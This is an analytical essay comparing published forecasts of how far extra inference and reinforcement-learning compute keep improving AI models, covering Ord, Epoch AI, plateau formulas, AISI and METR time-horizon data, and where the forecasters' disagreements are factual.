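No projection gives a date or a token budget at which more compute will stop helping AI models in general. The proposed limits range from a few dozen attempts per problem to a million times the compute a model used per task in training, and one forecaster thinks there may often be no limit. The estimates differ largely because the forecasters measure different things. They also disagree on some facts, mainly how far training can keep increasing the compute models put to use.

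### 100 times more thinking or 10,000 times more training

In late 2025, Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, compared the two plots with which OpenAI had introduced o1. A later version of the chart has relative numbers on its axes, and they show that both plots cover a hundredfold increase in compute. Over that range, accuracy on AIME rose from about 20% to 80% with more inference compute, but only from about 33% to 66% with more reinforcement learning. The second slope is roughly half the first, so reinforcement learning needs twice as many tenfold increases for the same gain:

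100 times more inference ≈ 100² = 10,000 times more reinforcement learning

The 10,000 figure is a round number. At 33 points per hundredfold increase, a gain of 60 points requires a factor of about 4,000. The training curve for o3, which rose from 26% to 88% over four orders of magnitude, implies a factor of about 7,000.

Ord checked the rule against pairs of models. OpenAI gave o3 ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, which under the rule should help about as much as using √10 (roughly three) times as many tokens. o3 did match o1's scores with about a third of the tokens. GPT-5 had a similar advantage over o3 on two other benchmarks, which would fit the rule if it had ten times as much reinforcement learning as o3, but OpenAI hasn't published that figure.

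Training compute sets the limit in this projection. Reinforcement learning at first used very little compute next to pre-training, the initial training on large amounts of text, so scaling it up added little to the total. In Ord's example, the tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute from o1 to o3 raises total training compute from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pre-training compute. Once the two stages use equal compute, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5, and later ones multiply it by nearly 10. A chart from xAI suggested that the two stages were already equal for its Grok 4 in July 2025.

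Ord estimates that developers had already increased reinforcement learning about a millionfold while at most doubling their training costs. Another millionfold increase would improve models about as much as one GPT generation, such as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Each generation took about 100 times more pre-training compute. Earlier estimates equate that with 1,000 times more inference, which under the squaring rule corresponds to a million times more reinforcement learning. For a model like Grok 4, this would mean replacing every chip in its data center with five new data centers of the same size, then using five years' worth of the world's electricity. Ord therefore expected "another jump or two" from 10 or 100 times more reinforcement learning, and no cheap increases after that.

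This leaves inference as the main way to spend more compute, and Ord predicts rising costs for it but no plateau. But if reinforcement learning stops being cheap, inference-time scaling could slow too. Ord's analysis of Claude 3.7 Sonnet found that reinforcement learning helped only a little at a fixed length of reasoning. Most of the gain came from letting the model make good use of about 30 times as many tokens. If this kind of training stops growing, the number of tokens a model can use productively may stop growing too.

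Epoch AI replied in February 2026, agreeing that when a model can already solve a task with enough inference, adding inference often takes less compute than adding reinforcement learning. But it considers the 10,000 figure weakly supported, because Ord read the slopes off a few points on charts that leave out important details. Better training algorithms can also make the slope steeper. In one study, at much smaller scales than o1, one method's slope was more than twice another's. If OpenAI's slope doubled, 100 times more reinforcement learning would match 100 times more inference, and a GPT generation's worth of improvement would take 1,000 times more reinforcement learning instead of a million times more.

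Epoch AI thinks such progress is likely, since OpenAI had little reason to economise on reinforcement learning while it was a small part of the costs. It also points out that Ord mostly counted longer reasoning and left out methods such as picking the best of many answers. Including them could make inference look even better and widen the gap Ord described. Ord's ranking of inference above reinforcement learning is therefore plausible for OpenAI's early reasoning models, but his ratio between the two could be wrong by orders of magnitude for today's models.

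### Did reasoning training slow down, and did progress slow with it?

In May 2025, Josh You of Epoch AI published a forecast about training compute, not the compute models use on a task. OpenAI had increased the compute it used for reasoning training tenfold between o1 and o3, which came out four months apart. Josh You expected this pace to end, perhaps within a year, once reasoning training used as much compute as the largest training runs. After that, it could grow only as fast as total training compute, about fourfold a year.

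We can check the timing with You's figures. The reinforcement learning for DeepSeek's R1 took about 6 × 10²³ operations, and the largest training runs exceeded 10²⁶, a gap of 2.2 orders of magnitude. If reinforcement learning compute grows tenfold every four months, it gains three orders of magnitude a year while the largest runs gain 0.6, so the gap closes in about 11 months. After that, each tenfold increase takes 20 months instead of four.

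The starting point was uncertain. Nobody outside OpenAI knew how much compute o1 had used, and a Microsoft model reached good scores with less than a thousandth of R1's reinforcement learning, partly by imitating another model's reasoning. Josh You also warned that developers might run out of suitable training problems. But better data and algorithms might keep progress fast even after compute growth slowed.

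The compute forecast looks roughly right. xAI's chart appeared two months later, and in November 2025 Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably close to the same point. You's more tentative suggestion that progress in reasoning models might then slow looks less accurate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025.

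The size of this speed-up is uncertain. METR estimated it at 1.9 times on Anthropic's own index of performance on checkable tasks, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (EconoTimes, *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025*, 2026). The estimate falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to AI helping with the research, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

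In November 2026, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist suggested another explanation for the speed-up in METR's report, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. On Epoch AI's index of model capabilities, OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's progress did not double in speed until late 2025. Anthropic may therefore have got the same boost from large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did. In that case each company sped up once, and the speed-up METR reported could be a one-time shift.

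METR's finding about training compute doesn't clearly rule this out, because a company can move compute from pre-training to reinforcement learning without increasing the total. If nostalgebraist is right, the slowdown You predicted may only be delayed. If METR is right about AI's help with research, progress could stay fast or speed up further even while compute grows slowly. We can't tell from either explanation how much of the improvement came from models using more tokens per task.

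### A plateau after a few dozen attempts

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling over Scaling*, give a formula for the point at which further attempts stop being worthwhile. They assume that every attempt has the same chance of success, p, and that the score can't exceed some maximum, F. After N attempts,

score = F × (1 − (1 − p)^N)

and one more attempt adds F × p × (1 − p)^N. The plateau begins when this gain falls below a threshold ε, which the user chooses:

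N* = ln(ε / (F × p)) / ln(1 − p), rounded up

With F = 100%, the formula puts the plateau at these numbers of attempts:

| Chance of success per attempt | Threshold of 1 point | 0.1 points | 0.01 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6 | 9 | 13 |
| 10% | 22 | 44 | 66 |
| 1% | 0 | 230 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 0 | 0 | 2,302 |

An N* of zero means that even the first attempt adds no more than the threshold. Someone trying to prove a famous theorem would pay for thousands of attempts, each with a 0.1% chance of success, so N* depends as much on the value of success as on the model.

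The rule also produces a plateau on any logarithmic curve, because it measures the gain from one more attempt. If a score rises by 10 points with every tenfold increase in attempts, each attempt after about the 43rd adds less than 0.1 points, which qualifies as a plateau under the rule. But continuing to 430 attempts would add another 10 points. Under AISI's rule, which measures the gain per tenfold increase, the same curve would count as still rising.

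Wang and colleagues tested the formula on two small models trained on R1's answers, with up to 32 attempts per problem. They describe the plateau as universal, but some of their results were still rising. When the smaller model's parallel attempts increased from eight to 32, the share of 2025 AIME problems it solved at least once rose from 40% to 56.7%, or five more of the 30 problems. On GPQA's science questions, that share flattened at 96.5%, but each question has four choices, so 32 random guesses would include the right one more than 99.9% of the time.

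The formula predicted the observed plateaus on one set of mathematics problems fairly well, with correlations of 0.77 and 0.80 for parallel attempts. Part of this agreement is automatic, because the researchers estimated p from the same 32 attempts in which they looked for the plateau. For successive attempts, the paper's appendix estimates p as k/32, rather than the usual 1/k, for a problem first solved in round k. This makes problems that take more rounds look easier.

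The model of successive attempts also assumes that a correct answer stays correct. In the experiments, the smaller model found the right answer to 70% of the 2024 AIME problems at some point in 32 rounds, but only 30% of its final answers were right. Wang and colleagues limit their claims to methods without an outside verifier, and a verifier could have kept many of the correct answers that the model later changed.

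### A limit for each level of training, or none at all

In August 2026, Ruiloba Portilla concluded from public benchmark results that each level of training compute has its own upper limit on what inference can add. The analysis was for a proposed international agreement that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Ord had worried that extra inference could make a model trained with 10²⁴ operations perform like one trained with 10²⁷.

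At Ruiloba Portilla's exchange rate of 1.4 orders of magnitude of inference for each order of magnitude of training, closing that gap would take about 16,000 times more inference compute. After correction, the same comparison supports lower rates of 0.7 to 1.2, at which it would take between 130 and 4,000 times more. Ruiloba Portilla expects scores to level off before the gap closes, but doesn't say at what compute budget. The data are too limited to show whether the limits are getting weaker, and they exclude repeated sampling. The plateaus may also result partly from combining different models in one curve.

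Tillman, writing in November 2026, is much more optimistic about compute extrapolation, meaning continued improvement beyond the per-task compute used in training. Tillman believes that in many cases it has either no absolute ceiling or a ceiling 1,000 to 1,000,000 times the training level. If a model's training tasks used up to 100,000 tokens, that ceiling would be 100 million to 100 billion tokens per task. At $1 per million tokens, a task at the ceiling would cost between $100 and $100,000.

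This is a guess, and Tillman presents it as a belief. In the published experiments on small models, extra tokens clearly helped only up to a multiple of 32, so even the low end of the guess is about 30 times larger than what has been shown. A high ceiling also doesn't mean that the model gains much before reaching it. For example, a model that gained 10 points per tenfold increase during training might gain only 1 point per tenfold increase afterwards. It could then have a ceiling of 1,000,000 and still gain just 6 points from the whole millionfold increase.

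An older estimate measures the room for growth in dollars. According to a podcast summary on the website tubegraph, Noam Brown compared a typical ChatGPT query, which cost about a penny, with the millions that people might pay for answers to critical problems. That is a range of eight orders of magnitude. METR's $10,000 runs are already six orders of magnitude above a penny, though most of that money went on experiments instead of tokens. The estimate covers what buyers might pay, and a model could stop improving long before spending reached that limit.

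### The projections side by side

| Projection | What it measures | Main assumption | Implied limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, late 2025 | Gains from reinforcement learning compared with inference | The slopes on OpenAI's charts continue | 10 to 100 times more reinforcement learning at an affordable price; no plateau for inference |
| Epoch AI, February 2026 | Cost of a given capability | Recent cost trends continue | None; costs fall 5- to 10-fold a year |
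| You at Epoch AI, May 2025 | Growth of reasoning training | Tenfold growth every few months until it reaches the largest training runs | Growth slows to about fourfold a year, perhaps by mid-2026 |
| Wang and colleagues, May 2025 | Gain from one more attempt | Constant chance of success, no verifier | Often a few dozen attempts, depending on the threshold |
| Ruiloba Portilla, August 2026 | Best score at a given level of training | Curves that combine models also describe single models | A limit for each level of training, with no number |
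| Tillman, November 2026 | Useful compute per task, relative to training | Models can recognise progress on long tasks | 1,000 to 1,000,000 times the training level, or none |
| Brown, in tubegraph's summary | Price of one answer | Some answers are worth millions of dollars | Eight orders of magnitude above a penny |

Only three of these limits can be converted into tokens per task. Wang and colleagues allowed up to 32,000 tokens per attempt, so a plateau at 44 attempts comes to at most 1.4 million tokens. Tillman's range is 100 million to 100 billion tokens for a model with a training level of 100,000 tokens. Brown's range ends at about a trillion tokens, assuming a top price of $1 million and a rate of $1 per million tokens. The highest figure is about 700,000 times the lowest, but the lowest comes from small models answering exam questions, while the highest assumes a hypothetical buyer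 with an extremely valuable problem.

### What 1,000 times more compute would do to the time horizon

Time horizons allow a more direct comparison. Suppose the horizon grows as a power of compute, so that 1,000 times as much compute multiplies it by 1,000^a. If a = 1, the horizon grows in direct proportion to compute and becomes 1,000 times as long.

In AISI's cybersecurity tests, the frontier time horizon rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. If the horizon grows in proportion to inference compute raised to the power a, these results give a = ln 7 / ln 20 = 0.65, and 1,000 times the compute would make the horizon about 90 times as long. In Greenblatt's example for Redwood Research, eight times the compute doubles the horizon, which gives a = 1/3 and a tenfold gain for the same increase in compute.

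The next table starts from AISI's horizon of 14 hours at 50 million tokens and raises the budget to 50 billion. The last row assumes logarithmic growth, where each tenfold increase in tokens adds as many hours as it did in AISI's data. Tokens cost $1 per million and human work $100 an hour, so the agent's run costs $50,000.

| How the horizon grows | Total growth | New horizon | Agent's cost relative to a person's |
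|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to compute | 1,000-fold | 14,000 hours | 4% |
| At AISI's slope | 90-fold | 1,260 hours | 40% |
| Twofold for 8 times the compute | 10-fold | 140 hours | 360% |
| By 9.2 hours per tenfold increase | 3-fold | 42 hours | 1,200% |

These horizons range from one week of full-time work to seven years. At the starting budget, the agent costs about 4% as much as a person, and under proportional growth it keeps that advantage indefinitely. At AISI's slope, the agent's cost reaches a person's after about four tenfold budget increases. It does so after about two in Greenblatt's example and slightly fewer than two with logarithmic growth.

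AISI's figures fit both the second row and the last, because a power law and a logarithmic curve can each pass exactly through two points. Measuring horizons at several budgets between 2.5 million and 50 million tokens would help tell the curves apart. Measuring them over the next few tenfold increases in budget would help more, since at 500 million tokens the power law already predicts 62 hours and the logarithmic curve 23 hours.

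Even if the power law is right, small errors in the starting figures have large effects on the projected gain. The gain from 1,000 times more compute would be about 170-fold if the horizon at the smaller budget was 1.5 hours, but 35-fold if it was 3 hours. The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation beyond the longest task in the set. AISI measured the slope over 1.3 orders of magnitude, and the calculation extends it over three more.

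The slope may also not hold for other work. AISI's challenges have a hidden text that shows at once whether the model has succeeded, and few jobs provide such a clear signal. Greenblatt's numbers are illustrative and apply to fields where checking is easy. Even in those fields, Greenblatt thinks returns might eventually become very poor and leave agents at an exponential disadvantage to people. On some tasks, the horizon may stop growing.

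AISI's comparison across tasks found that the tokens needed for a solution grow roughly in proportion to human time. But it includes only tasks that some model solved, so it doesn't show whether extra tokens would let a model solve longer tasks. On the arithmetic and algorithm problems that Eliassi-Rad studied, the length of the models' answers grew only as a power of problem size, but their chance of success fell exponentially, so no one could have predicted the failures from the number of tokens a larger problem normally takes.

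### How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasters have missed in both directions. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, recalls finding some arguments for very fast progress in 2025 fairly convincing. Developers were greatly increasing reinforcement learning, which might have raised the 50% time horizon on METR's tasks to eight hours by August, but it didn't. Horizons did grow faster in 2025, doubling about every 135 days, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 over the longer run. However, there were no very large jumps, despite much more reinforcement learning and several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's.

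The eight-hour horizon may have come only about half a year later. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026, ran from 5 to 66 hours. This fits Ord's charts, which suggested that more reinforcement learning helps steadily but takes a lot of compute, although better algorithms could have produced the same trend.

Other forecasts were too low. The RE-Bench paper expected scores to flatten soon with repeated attempts, but they kept rising. You's forecast was right about compute but has so far been wrong, at least for Anthropic, about the slowdown that might follow. These few cases suggest that compute growth is easier to predict than what developers will get from it. A handful of published numbers was enough to estimate roughly when reasoning training would catch up with the largest training runs, but no similar calculation was available for new algorithms or for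 AI's help with research.

### Which disagreements are about facts?

Ord and Epoch AI disagree about how much reinforcement learning it takes to match a given amount of inference. Developers could settle this by publishing training curves for recent models, with the amounts of compute on the axes. METR and nostalgebraist disagree about what caused Anthropic's speed-up. Evidence from the next few years may help resolve this, because a delayed boost from reinforcement learning should fade, while a boost from AI research assistance could keep growing.

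To test whether large models can use 1,000 times their training level, a developer would have to run one fixed model at increasing budgets, on tasks hard enough to leave room for improvement, and publish the model's training level. Nobody has published such a test for a leading model.

Wang and colleagues can report a plateau where AISI sees a rising curve because they measure the gain per attempt, while AISI measures the gain per tenfold increase. Ord and Greenblatt also disagree partly because they use different measures. Ord looks at the cost of each task, and Greenblatt looks at that cost as a share of a person's pay. Their only factual disagreement is over how much of recent progress came from spending a larger share of human pay.

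Ruiloba Portilla and Tillman also contradict each other less than it seems. Suppose a model trained on tasks of up to 100,000 tokens stops improving at 1 billion. It has an upper limit, as Ruiloba Portilla expects of any model with a given amount of training, and it has extrapolated 10,000-fold, which is well inside Tillman's range. They would disagree about the facts if Ruiloba Portilla predicted a plateau for this model at, say, 1 million tokens, but Ruiloba Portilla's analysis gives no such number.
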